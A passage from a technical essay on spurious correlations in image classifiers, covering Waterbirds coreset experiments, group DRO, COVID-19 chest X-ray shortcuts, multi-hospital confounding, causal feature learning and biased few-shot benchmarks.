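Shrinking the training set while keeping the share of counterexamples constant shows directly whether less data increases reliance on a spurious feature. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, as part of a larger study of coresets, which are small subsets chosen to stand in for a full dataset. They drew random subsets of Waterbirds with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds where possible. This keeps the share of counterexamples near 5 per cent, because that is their share in each class. They also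 made more passes through the smaller subsets, so that every network had the same number of training steps.

As the subsets shrank, worst-group accuracy fell substantially while average accuracy stayed high. This would happen if the networks relied increasingly on the background, which is enough for an average accuracy of 95 per cent. However, worst-group accuracy would also fall if the networks became worse at recognising birds. The two explanations overlap, because a network that can't recognise the bird has to rely mostly on the background.

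Networks trained on random subsets 40 per cent of the original size, about 1,900 images, had a worst-group accuracy of 58.2 per cent. Worst-group accuracy was 83.3 per cent with subsets of the same nominal size in which the four groups were as equal as the supply of images allowed. The network can therefore learn to recognise the birds at that size, and most of the errors in the random subsets come from the skewed backgrounds.

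The 58.2 per cent is also close to the 60.0 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 with the full training set. Discarding more than half of the images apparently made little difference, probably because equalising the classes keeps most of the waterbirds, including about 48 of the 56 on land, and discards mainly landbirds on land. A random subset of 10 per cent contains only about 12 waterbirds on land. This suggests that the number of counterexamples matters as well as their share, although the two studies used different training settings.

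Dharmasiri and colleagues also chose subsets by difficulty. One of their scores measures how far a trained network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label. A network that relies on the background tends to get counterexamples wrong, so the difficult images include many of them. When 40 per cent of Waterbirds was kept, the most difficult images gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for the easiest. On CelebA, the easy images did better, with 79.0 per cent compared with 38.3 per cent for the difficult ones.

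Choosing difficult images also stopped working in subsets smaller than about 10 per cent of Waterbirds. The most difficult images had the weakest correlation between bird and background, but they produced poor classifiers. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested whether balance alone was enough by drawing equal numbers of images from each group in different ways. The most difficult images within each group gave worse results than random or easy ones. A very difficult image may have a wrong label or show something so unusual that the network learns little from it about other birds. Leaving out the most difficult 3 per cent of the training images before choosing a subset improved the results for subsets of 2 or 5 per cent (about 100 or 240 images). In very small subsets, the easiest images generally gave higher average and worst-group accuracy than the most difficult ones, but worst-group accuracy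 with the easiest images was still well below that of a random subset.

### Reweighting and subsampling

If the groups are known, one can give the rare ones more influence. Reweighting Waterbirds makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. A related method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) compared both with ordinary training on Waterbirds, choosing the settings for each method on the balanced validation set:

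| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Reweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |

These gains depend on stopping the network from fitting every training image, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. Even then, the network generalises less well on small groups. With a strong penalty, group DRO was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on new images of waterbirds on land than on those in the training set, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term C/√n_g to the error of each group, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. The term is eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more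 weight on reducing the rare group's error. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent.

Subsampling balances the groups by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds this leaves 56 images in each group, a total of 224, which is less than 5 per cent of the training set. Subsampling worked well with large models in the 2020 experiments because it removes the advantage of memorising the exceptions. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset got 15.1 per cent of its worst group wrong, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best reweighted model, with about the same average error.

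Either success would be hard to repeat with a small dataset. The balanced subset of CelebA has about 5,500 images, more than the whole Waterbirds training set. The balanced subset of Waterbirds has only 224 images, but the model in that experiment used features from a pretrained network and only had to learn how to combine them.

If a random sample of 100 Waterbirds images contained only one waterbird on land, subsampling would leave four photographs, one from each group. Reweighting would keep all 100 but give a quarter of the total weight to the image of that waterbird, so the model would fit that particular bird in front of that patch of bamboo. In the 31 per cent of samples that have no waterbird on land, there is no such image to reweight or match.

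Both methods also require somebody to label the groups, though the labels needn't be perfect. In a CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) replaced gender with lipstick, a related attribute, and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9 per cent on the original four groups, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct labels and 37.8 per cent for ordinary training. But CelebA has 162,770 training images. Dividing Waterbirds as finely would split its 56 waterbirds on land into 16 groups averaging 3.5 images each.

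When a group has only a handful of members, finding new ones is likely to help more than redistributing weight among the existing ones. At the rate in the training set, collecting another 50 waterbirds on land would take about 4,300 randomly chosen photographs. A photographer who looked specifically for waterbirds on land would need far fewer.

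## COVID-19 chest X-rays collected from separate sources

The Waterbirds training set has 240 counterexamples, but many of the datasets that researchers used in 2020 to train COVID-19 classifiers on chest X-rays had none. All the X-rays of infected patients came from one collection and all the others came from elsewhere, so any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering on the images, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

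### A few hundred positive images

COVID-19 was new, so X-rays of infected patients were scarce. Many researchers got them from GitHub-COVID, a public repository of images taken from websites and the figures of scientific papers. For X-rays of patients without COVID-19, researchers used much larger existing collections.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built one dataset in this way. They built a second from two repositories that seemed better matched, since both came from the region of Valencia in Spain:

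| | Repository | Images | Patients | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I, positive | GitHub-COVID | 408 | 262 | Publications and websites |
| Dataset I, negative | ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | One hospital in the United States |
| Dataset II, positive | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,015 | Several hospitals around Valencia |
| Dataset II, negative | PadChest | 96,270 | 63,939 | One hospital in Valencia |

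DeGrave and colleagues left out side views and X-rays of patients lying down. They then trained a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, on each dataset. They tested each network on X-rays of other patients from the same dataset (the internal test) and on the other dataset (the external test). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

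The network trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on the internal test and 0.76 on the external test, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The network trained on Dataset II had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.70. DeGrave and colleagues had expected Dataset II to cause less trouble, but its positive and negative images still came from different repositories, which covered different periods and mostly different hospitals. The result therefore doesn't show how well a classifier would do if the same hospitals had supplied both kinds of image over the same months.

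The external test might also have been harder for reasons unrelated to spurious features. X-rays published as figures tend to show visible signs of disease, while a patient in Valencia could count as positive on a laboratory test alone. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Valencia images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained. Simpler models didn't close the gap either, and model size had also made little difference on Waterbirds under ordinary training.

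### Letters, shoulders and image borders

To see which parts of the X-rays the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers (letters that mark the patient's left or right side), the edges of the image and the diaphragm, where radiologists don't usually look for COVID-19.

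They then trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a real change in diagnosis would, but it also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to their new class. This shows that the alterations included most of what the classifiers relied on, but it doesn't separate the effect of changing the lungs from that of changing the markers.

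Editing X-rays by hand can show whether the network uses a particular feature. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and the positive image's odds fell by a factor of about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Each figure comes from a single image, so it shows that the network could use the feature but not how often the feature determined a prediction.

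Even the external AUC of 0.76 may be partly due to spurious features. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could use it in either. Networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance was due to features that carried over.

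### Why the number of sources matters more than the number of images

In a statement from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls a complete match between source and label "worst-case confounding". The source of an image then predicts its label as grass predicts cows, but with no exceptions like a cow on sand.

The earlier calculation for chance matches also applies here, with sources in place of examples. Suppose that each source supplies only positive or only negative images, and that there are p yes-or-no properties, such as a black border, that are the same for every image from a source. If these properties vary at random between k sources, the expected number that separate the labels perfectly is

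$$p \cdot 2^{1-k}$$

With 1,000 such properties, this is 500 for two sources and about 2 for ten. The number of images doesn't appear in the formula. More images help a network learn what lungs look like, but the effective sample size for telling the disease apart from source-specific properties is the number of independent sources.

Sources can be hard to count. The images in GitHub-COVID came from many places, but most were taken from figures in scientific papers, and some had arrows or other annotations added, which no image in ChestX-ray14 has. For this reason, they are closer to one source than to dozens.

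As with the grass behind the cows, a random test set can't reveal the problem. Holding out a whole source for testing doesn't work either, because with only two sources, the training set would have a single label. Some methods are designed to remove information about the source from a network's features, but when source and label always coincide, this also removes information about the label. Methods that look for relations shared across environments have the same difficulty.

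A hospital that supplies both positive and negative images helps much more, because its usual lettering and borders appear with both labels. But some spurious features can remain even within one hospital. For example, staff often X-ray patients from the front if they are too sick to stand for the usual view from behind, so the view may correlate with how ill the patient is.

### The verdict on the classifiers of 2020

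Internal tests were the norm. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after screening titles and abstracts, and examined 61 in detail after excluding those that were off topic or poorly documented. Only 13 of the 61 reported an external test, and one of those unknowingly used data on which the model had been trained. (The journal version of *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* includes 62 studies.)

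The review judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use, for reasons that included missing details and small test sets as well as spurious features. Some models may therefore have been rejected for faults other than learning to recognise the source of an X-ray, but many of the datasets made that shortcut possible. In 16 of the 61 studies, the comparison group came from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a classifier could do well by distinguishing children from adults.

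Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the images. A classifier could still identify the source of an image with an AUC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

Researchers often combined existing collections and released them under new names. One of these "Frankenstein datasets" included the same collection twice, once directly and once as part of another collection. A researcher who trained a model on one collection and tested it on another might therefore have used some of the same images for both. In the Allen School's statement, DeGrave judges that the models he studied were rarely or never used clinically, partly because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

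### When a second hospital makes things worse

Adding data from another hospital can create a spurious correlation that was not there before. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less* with four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays each, treating each collection as one hospital. They used nine yes-or-no labels, such as whether the patient had pneumonia. For each label, they trained one network on a single hospital and another on the same hospital plus a second one, then tested each network on new images from both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy over four groups, the patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

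Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43 per cent, even though it made the training data more like the test data. With the number of training images held fixed, the share rose to 51 per cent.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to differences in how common each disease was. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8 per cent of the images in one collection and 1.3 per cent in another. Knowing the hospital doesn't help to predict pneumonia within either collection, but in the combined data an image from one hospital is five times as likely to show pneumonia as an image from the other. A network can therefore reduce its average error by recognising the hospital. It will tend to miss pneumonia where the disease is rarer and overdiagnose it where it is more common.

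Hospitals are easy to recognise from the X-rays. A network trained on only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image told two of the collections from the other two with 99.6 per cent accuracy. In 37 of the 47 cases of harm, accuracy rose for patients whose label could be predicted correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others, as expected if the network was using the hospital to predict the label.

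Part of the harm may have a simpler explanation. Adding a hospital where a disease is rarer lowers the overall share of sick patients in the training data, which makes the network less likely to predict the disease at any hospital, even if it can't tell the hospitals apart. For most diseases, adding a hospital tended to do more harm the rarer the disease was there. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16 per cent, probably because the networks missed most of the sick patients in at least one hospital.

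Compton and colleagues also tried balancing the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer, until both hospitals had the same rate. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, but the balanced data beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing also raises the overall share of sick patients, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded useful data. It was impossible for the early COVID-19 datasets, because the disease rate was 100 per cent in one source and zero in the other.

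Adding hospitals helped in more than half of the comparisons, so researchers need not avoid it, but what they add matters as well as how much. In *Is More Data All You Need?*, Vlontzos, Reynaud and Kainz (2022) enlarged a set of 5,000 artificially distorted digits to 10,000. When they added images at random, a previously misclassified image had about a 9 per cent chance of being classified correctly. Drawing the additions mainly from that image's own class roughly doubled the chance. For the COVID-19 classifiers, the equivalent would have been adding negative images from the hospitals that supplied the positive ones.

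### Source shortcuts since 2025

Newer and larger models can still identify the source of a medical image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models identified the source almost perfectly across the same four collections that Compton and colleagues used. Foundation models, which are large pretrained models meant for many tasks, also encode the source. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 such models on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several grouped images more strongly by centre than by biological class. When the researchers deliberately linked centres to labels, models that encoded more information about the centre made more errors.

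A model's features can reveal an image's source even if the model doesn't use the source to make predictions. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that the features of brain-scan models reveal where a scan was made even before pretraining, because the images contain this information and a network with random parameters preserves some of it. Showing that a model relies on the source requires changing the marks the source leaves on an image and checking whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did, or testing the model on data where the link between source and label differs. For brain scans, *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes models' failures on new datasets to the way they encode the content of each dataset.

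Removing information about the source from a model's features can work when source and label are not too closely linked. In one experiment in the 2026 review, adding a filter to a tissue-image model called UNI reduced the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review warns that such filters can also remove real differences between hospitals' patients. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several remedies and found that combining rebalanced data with training that separates disease features from spurious ones worked best.

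Cropping the images to the lungs does not reliably improve performance on external data. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), networks trained on images without the relevant organ did little better than guessing on external data, and networks trained on the organ alone often did no better. For several conditions, including pneumonia, networks trained on full images did best, though still far worse than on their own datasets.

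Careful collection prevents at least some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists. The same test found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals, one of them from a single site. Data from one site can still contain other spurious features. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network trained on X-rays from one hospital to detect collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.940 on images showing a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the network did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

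External tests alone don't reveal such features, and researchers still don't always look for them. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) presents a classifier that distinguishes COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia. Its developers trained it on public data and tested it at one outside hospital, with only 59 cases of other viral pneumonia. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether it relied on markers, borders or anything else outside the lungs.

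## Why causal feature learning grew up on large datasets

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to find out which parts their networks used. Manipulating images is also central to the method Chalupka and colleagues proposed in 2014, which gave causal feature learning its name. The method needs few manipulations, but only after a large number of observations.

### Grouping images by what they predict

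Consider again the images with horizontal bars, which make a viewer's behaviour more likely, and vertical bars, which merely share a hidden cause with it. Suppose that each kind of bar appears in half of the images, independently of the other, and that the behaviour follows with these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Image contains | Probability when one merely observes the image | Probability when an experimenter chose the image |
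|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The two columns differ because an experimenter's choice of image does not affect the hidden variable. Without a horizontal bar, the behaviour occurs with probability 0.10 if the hidden variable is off and 0.40 if it is on. In ordinary observation, the vertical bar indicates which probability applies. In an experiment, the hidden variable is on half the time whatever the image shows, so the probability is the average of the two, 0.25.

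The method first groups images with the same probability in the middle column into what Chalupka and colleagues call observational classes, of which there are four here. Images with the same probability in the right-hand column form a causal class, giving two causal classes. The causal feature is what distinguishes the causal classes, in this case the horizontal bar. The vertical bar is spurious because it only distinguishes observational classes within the same causal class.

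According to the causal coarsening theorem, each observational class almost always lies entirely within one causal class. In other words, two images that predict the behaviour equally well almost always have the same effect on it. One can therefore find the causal classes by merging observational classes, without splitting any.

The theorem fails only if two images with different effects have the same predictive probability, which requires the hidden variable to cancel the difference between their effects exactly. Chalupka and colleagues write this coincidence as a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities. They then show that the theorem holds "almost always", in the sense that the equation's solutions take up no volume in the space of all possible probabilities, much as a line takes up no area on a page.

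Such coincidences are still possible, and the paper gives numerical examples. One could also occur with the bars. If both kinds of bar were exactly equally correlated with the behaviour, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would have the same predictive probability and so form a single observational class, even though only the horizontal bar has an effect. The theorem treats exact ties as infinitely unlikely, but it doesn't rule out near ties, and with a small dataset one can't tell a near tie from an exact one.

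### Few experiments, many observations

After grouping the images, the experimenter picks one from each observational class, shows it to viewers and records how often the behaviour follows. By the theorem, the result applies to every other image in the class, so they all get the same causal label. Finally, the experimenter trains a neural network to predict these labels from the images.

The number of experiments therefore grows with the number of observational classes, not the number of images. The bars require four experiments whether the dataset has a thousand images or a million. Each experiment requires showing the same image repeatedly, but 30 presentations of each image would usually be enough to distinguish probabilities as far apart as 0.25 and 0.65. Testing every possible image would be infeasible, because there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels.

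This saving depends on already knowing the observational classes. The published algorithm takes a list of images and their predictive probabilities. Real data usually contain only one outcome per image, which is whether the viewer responded. Estimating a probability from such data requires pooling the outcomes of many images without knowing in advance which ones belong to the same class. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a parenthesis, saying that one image per class is enough "ignoring sampling issues".

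Even if the images have already been sorted correctly by the bars they contain, an analyst needs about 200 observations of each group to separate a probability of 0.40 from one of 0.50 by two standard errors. Separating 0.40 from 0.41 takes about 19,000. With much less data, an analyst might well put the vertical-only and horizontal-only images into one class. An experiment on an image from one group would then give the wrong causal label to every image in the other group, which makes up a quarter of the dataset. The opposite mistake, splitting a correct class into several, only requires some extra experiments. If experiments are easy to run, it is therefore safer to have too many classes than too few.

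The experiments in the 2014 paper needed many more manipulations than the theorem might suggest. Chalupka and colleagues wanted a "manipulator", a procedure that changes an image as little as possible while changing its effect. For the bars, they trained a small network on the causal labels and used it to alter images. Almost 40 per cent of the alterations failed to change the effect. They then added the altered images, labelled with their true effects, to the training data and repeated the process. After 20 rounds, the failure rate was about 6 per cent. Correct labels for the original images were evidently not enough to teach the network which pixels mattered.

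In a second experiment, people judged which handwritten digit they saw. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, one per digit, on 5,000 images each. In every round, the networks altered a total of 10,000 images and five people labelled each one, giving 50,000 judgements.

Later versions of the method were also designed for plentiful data. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) recommends it for fields where detailed measurements are easy to get but nobody yet knows which larger-scale variables matter. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) applies it to records of winds and sea surface temperatures. Nobody can set the winds over an ocean by experiment, so that study had only observations and could not do the merging step.

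Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, extended the theorem to continuous outcomes, such as income, by sorting them into intervals. They applied the method to social-science tables, including one on voting, and report that it reduced the number of variables while revealing groups that respond differently. The first step is still to train a neural network to estimate how the outcome is distributed for each combination of characteristics. Huang and colleagues also point out that the grouping is useless if every combination has a slightly different effect, because no two combinations would belong together. Wider intervals make more combinations count as equal but obscure real differences.

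### Theory and neural networks

Researchers have documented two reasons why work on causal features paid little attention to small samples. The first is that theorists began by asking which causal facts one could learn from unlimited data. They call a causal fact identifiable if no rival explanation would produce the same data. For example, observations of the bars alone are compatible both with vertical bars causing the behaviour and with a hidden variable causing it. More observations wouldn't decide between these explanations, so it makes sense to settle what is identifiable before asking how many examples one needs.

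*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) illustrates this order of work. It includes a table comparing results on causal representation learning, the attempt to recover hidden causal variables from raw data. The table lists the kind of data each result requires, its assumptions and what it shows can be identified, but not the number of examples. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) still describe estimation from finite samples as "poorly understood" and know of only one earlier work that bounds the error.

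The other documented reason is that many methods rely on neural networks, which usually need a lot of data. Ton, Sejdinovic and Fukumizu (2021), in *Meta Learning for Causal Direction*, make this criticism of methods that decide which of two variables causes the other. One such method trains a network to generate Y from X and another to generate X from Y, then picks the direction that fits better. With few examples, both networks fit poorly, so the comparison is unreliable. Other methods learn from artificial datasets whose causal direction is known, and Ton and colleagues note that these methods can need up to 10,000 such datasets.

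Some researchers also thought large datasets made causal learning possible. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms*, write that causal questions were becoming answerable because large datasets may contain enough samples to show how the observed variables vary together. Larger samples should reduce chance correlations, but they don't help with confounded features such as the grass behind the cows.

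### Large benchmarks

Most of the standard benchmarks for spurious features have large training sets. Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, consists of handwritten digits in two colours that usually match the label during training. WILDS is a collection of datasets in which the training and test data differ in some realistic way, such as coming from different hospitals. Two of its datasets appear here next to Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST:

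| Benchmark | Task | Training examples | Groups or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| Colored MNIST | Low or high digit | 50,000 | 2 environments |
| iWildCam (WILDS) | Species of animal | 129,809 | 243 cameras |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Tumour or healthy tissue | 302,436 | 3 hospitals |

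These datasets are large only in the number of examples. Camelyon17 has more than sixty times as many training images as Waterbirds, but its images are small patches cut from 30 microscope slides, ten from each of only three hospitals. Research on these benchmarks has therefore always dealt with shortages of counterexamples and environments, but it has mostly left out shortages of examples.

The benchmarks plausibly steered researchers away from small training sets, though this is an inference, not a documented fact. Anyone who proposes a new method has to compare it with published results, which come from the full datasets. Even *MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for spurious features in few-shot learning, provides 156,666 images for the training that precedes the few-shot test.

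### Small test groups give noisy scores

Benchmark designers also have a statistical reason to prefer large datasets. If a model classifies a share p of some group correctly, its measured accuracy on n test images from that group has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical size of the difference between measured and true accuracy. With 20 test images, it is 11 percentage points for a model that is right half the time and 9 points for one that is right 80 per cent of the time. The Waterbirds test set has 642 images of waterbirds on land, so the standard error for a model with 60 per cent accuracy on them is about 2 points.

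Comparing two methods takes more images still. Suppose one method is right 80 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent, and a researcher tests them on separate sets of images. For the difference to be two standard errors, each method needs about 460 test images from the group in question. At the rate in the Waterbirds training set, finding 460 waterbirds on land would take some 39,000 randomly chosen photographs. (Testing both methods on the same images usually reduces the number, because some images are easy or hard for both.)

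Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low when the test groups are small, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent in each of four groups, and each group has 20 test images, the lowest of the four measured accuracies averages about 71 per cent, so the model appears to have a weak group when it has none.

However, the noise of small test groups only justifies a large test set. A researcher can train on 100 Waterbirds images and still evaluate on all 5,794 test images, and Dharmasiri and colleagues trained on small subsets of Waterbirds in 2025. So the noise can't explain why so few studies have used small training sets. It is a more serious problem for people who have only a small dataset of their own. If they set aside 20 counterexamples for testing, they can't train on them, and they still learn little about whether a remedy has worked.

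### Is the area understudied?

Zhang and colleagues write that the problem of spurious correlations in few-shot classification "remains understudied", and they attribute this to a lack of suitable benchmarks. Lee and colleagues make a similar complaint about finite samples in causal representation learning. Both groups offer to fill the gap they describe, which gives them some reason to emphasise it. Their complaints also concern these specific problems rather than small datasets in general. Zhang and colleagues do cite two earlier studies, from 2020 and 2021, whose experiments showed that spurious correlations matter in few-shot learning.

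Researchers in neighbouring areas have also worked on small samples. To address the weakness they criticised, Ton and colleagues train a single network on many datasets whose causal direction is known, so that it can adapt to a new dataset without being retrained. Their problems have at most 1,500 data points each, and they report that accuracy stays high across different dataset sizes. However, the method can make up for a shortage of examples only when a collection of similar datasets with known answers is available.

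The claim is least convincing for statistics. Choosing among already defined variables is an old problem, and studies of it often have few examples. The 2015 gene study by Fan and colleagues, for instance, had 90 people. Chalupka and colleagues distinguish their method from causal feature selection, which picks causes from a list of candidate variables, and they cite work on such selection from 2007 and 2008. Lee and colleagues credit statisticians with precise finite-sample results for factor models, which explain many measurements by a few hidden variables. They add that these statisticians were less interested in how the hidden variables affect one another.

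A table with 20 named columns is easier to learn from than an image because the candidate features are already there. A network that learns from raw images or text has to use the same few examples both to construct features and to choose between them. "Understudied" best describes deep learning on raw data with few examples. It doesn't describe the shortage of counterexamples, which is the focus of Waterbirds and of methods such as group DRO.

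The most recent overview of the field supports this narrower claim. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Causal Feature Learning in Deep Learning Image Classification Models*, use the name for far more than the method of 2014. They divide the field into four branches, and they find weaknesses in each:

| Branch | Aim | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal feature discovery | Work out a graph of what causes what | Immature methods for images; poor generalisation |
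| Causal effect estimation | Measure how much a feature affects the outcome | Needs observable confounders and strong assumptions; slow |
| Causal representation learning | Extract a few causal variables from many pixels | Reliance on prior knowledge; weak evaluation; high cost |
| Spurious correlation removal | Eliminate non-causal features | Poor generalisation |

Most of these weaknesses are likely to be worse with few examples. Strong assumptions and prior knowledge matter more when there is little data to check them against, and weak evaluation is hard to improve with small test groups. But Wang and colleagues mention a shortage of samples only as a topic for future research, and only for effect estimation. That shortage includes counterfactual samples, which are images of how the same scene would look if one feature were different. Datasets of any size lack such images unless somebody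 makes them.

They suggest using generative AI to supply the missing samples. This could help if the generator has learned from other data what a cow looks like on sand. A generator trained only on the original ten photographs would add no evidence about which parts of the picture belong to the cow.

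## Recognising new objects from one or five photographs

A few-shot learner learns from earlier training on other classes which kinds of features usually tell objects apart. The support set, with perhaps one photograph of each new class, adds little evidence about which features matter for those classes. If the only photograph of an okapi shows a fence and the only photograph of a tapir shows mud, the fence and the mud separate the two classes as well as the animals do.

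By the earlier formula for random yes-or-no features, only about 1 in 256 such coincidences remain when the number of photographs of each class increases from one to five. Features of real photographs don't fit the formula exactly, but a few more examples still eliminate most coincidences if they are drawn at random.

### Planting an attribute in the support set

*Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) presents FewSTAB, a procedure that builds misleading few-shot tasks from existing photographs. An image-captioning model first describes every test photograph, and a second program extracts the nouns and adjectives, such as "water", "green" or "table", as the photograph's attributes. An attribute counts as spurious for a class if some photographs of the class have it and others don't.

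Each task has five classes, and the procedure picks one attribute at random for each, such as water for lions. Every lion in the support set appears with water and without any of the attributes picked for the other four classes. The query photographs of lions have no water and, where enough suitable photographs exist, contain an attribute paired with another class in the support set. A classifier that has learned to associate water with lions will probably mistake these lions for another class. Among the remaining candidates, the procedure favours those with few other common attributes, so that the classifier can't succeed through a different shortcut.

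FewSTAB deliberately selects photographs so that lions and water are perfectly correlated in the support set, even if they aren't correlated in the whole collection. It therefore imitates a correlation that arises by chance in a small sample, unlike Waterbirds, which imitates a lasting link between birds and backgrounds.

Zheng and colleagues compared ten few-shot methods on 3,000 of these biased tasks and on randomly drawn ones. Their main collection was miniImageNet, which has 600 photographs of each of 100 classes and reserves 20 classes for testing. They scored each method by its worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the five classes it did worst on, averaged over tasks. The table shows four of the methods and the mean of all ten, in per cent:

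| Method | One photograph, random | One photograph, biased | Five photographs, random | Five photographs, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOIL | 14.93 | 12.48 | 15.21 | 13.09 |
| ProtoNet | 21.96 | 14.03 | 51.95 | 32.07 |
| RENet | 28.85 | 19.10 | 56.52 | 36.19 |
| RFS | 27.12 | 18.00 | 55.66 | 36.85 |
| Mean of ten methods | 22.3 | 15.1 | 43.9 | 28.8 |

ProtoNet, short for prototypical network, is the simplest of the four. It averages the features of each class's support photographs and assigns a query photograph to the class with the nearest average. With five photographs per class, its worst-class accuracy fell from 51.95 per cent on random tasks to 32.07 per cent on biased ones. The mean drop over the ten methods was 15.05 percentage points, compared with 26.12 on tieredImageNet, a larger collection, and 14.72 on CUB-200, which contains only birds.

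All these scores look low, partly because worst-class accuracy, like worst-group accuracy, comes out too low when the test groups are small. ProtoNet's average accuracy on the random tasks was 74.46 per cent. With 15 query photographs per class, a classifier with that accuracy on every class would have a measured worst-class accuracy of about 61 per cent, and one that guessed at random would have about 9 per cent. This effect lowers scores on random and biased tasks alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

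### How much of the drop the planted attribute explains

Zheng and colleagues also varied how they chose the photographs. These are the mean drops for the ten methods on miniImageNet, with five support photographs per class:

| Support photographs | Query photographs | Mean drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Share the planted attribute | Lack their own class's attribute | 5.13 |
| Share the planted attribute | Also have another class's attribute | 13.30 |
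| Share the planted attribute | Also have few other common attributes | 15.05 |
| Random | Same as in the row above | 6.67 |

A classifier's accuracy falls by about 5 points when a familiar attribute is missing, and by much more when the photograph contains an attribute associated with a different class. The last row is a control in which the support sets had no planted attribute. Accuracy still fell by 6.67 points, so the planted attribute accounts for roughly 8 of the 15 points. Some of the 6.67-point drop may come from attributes that the random support photographs happened to share, but a photograph of a lion without any of its usual surroundings may also be harder to recognise.

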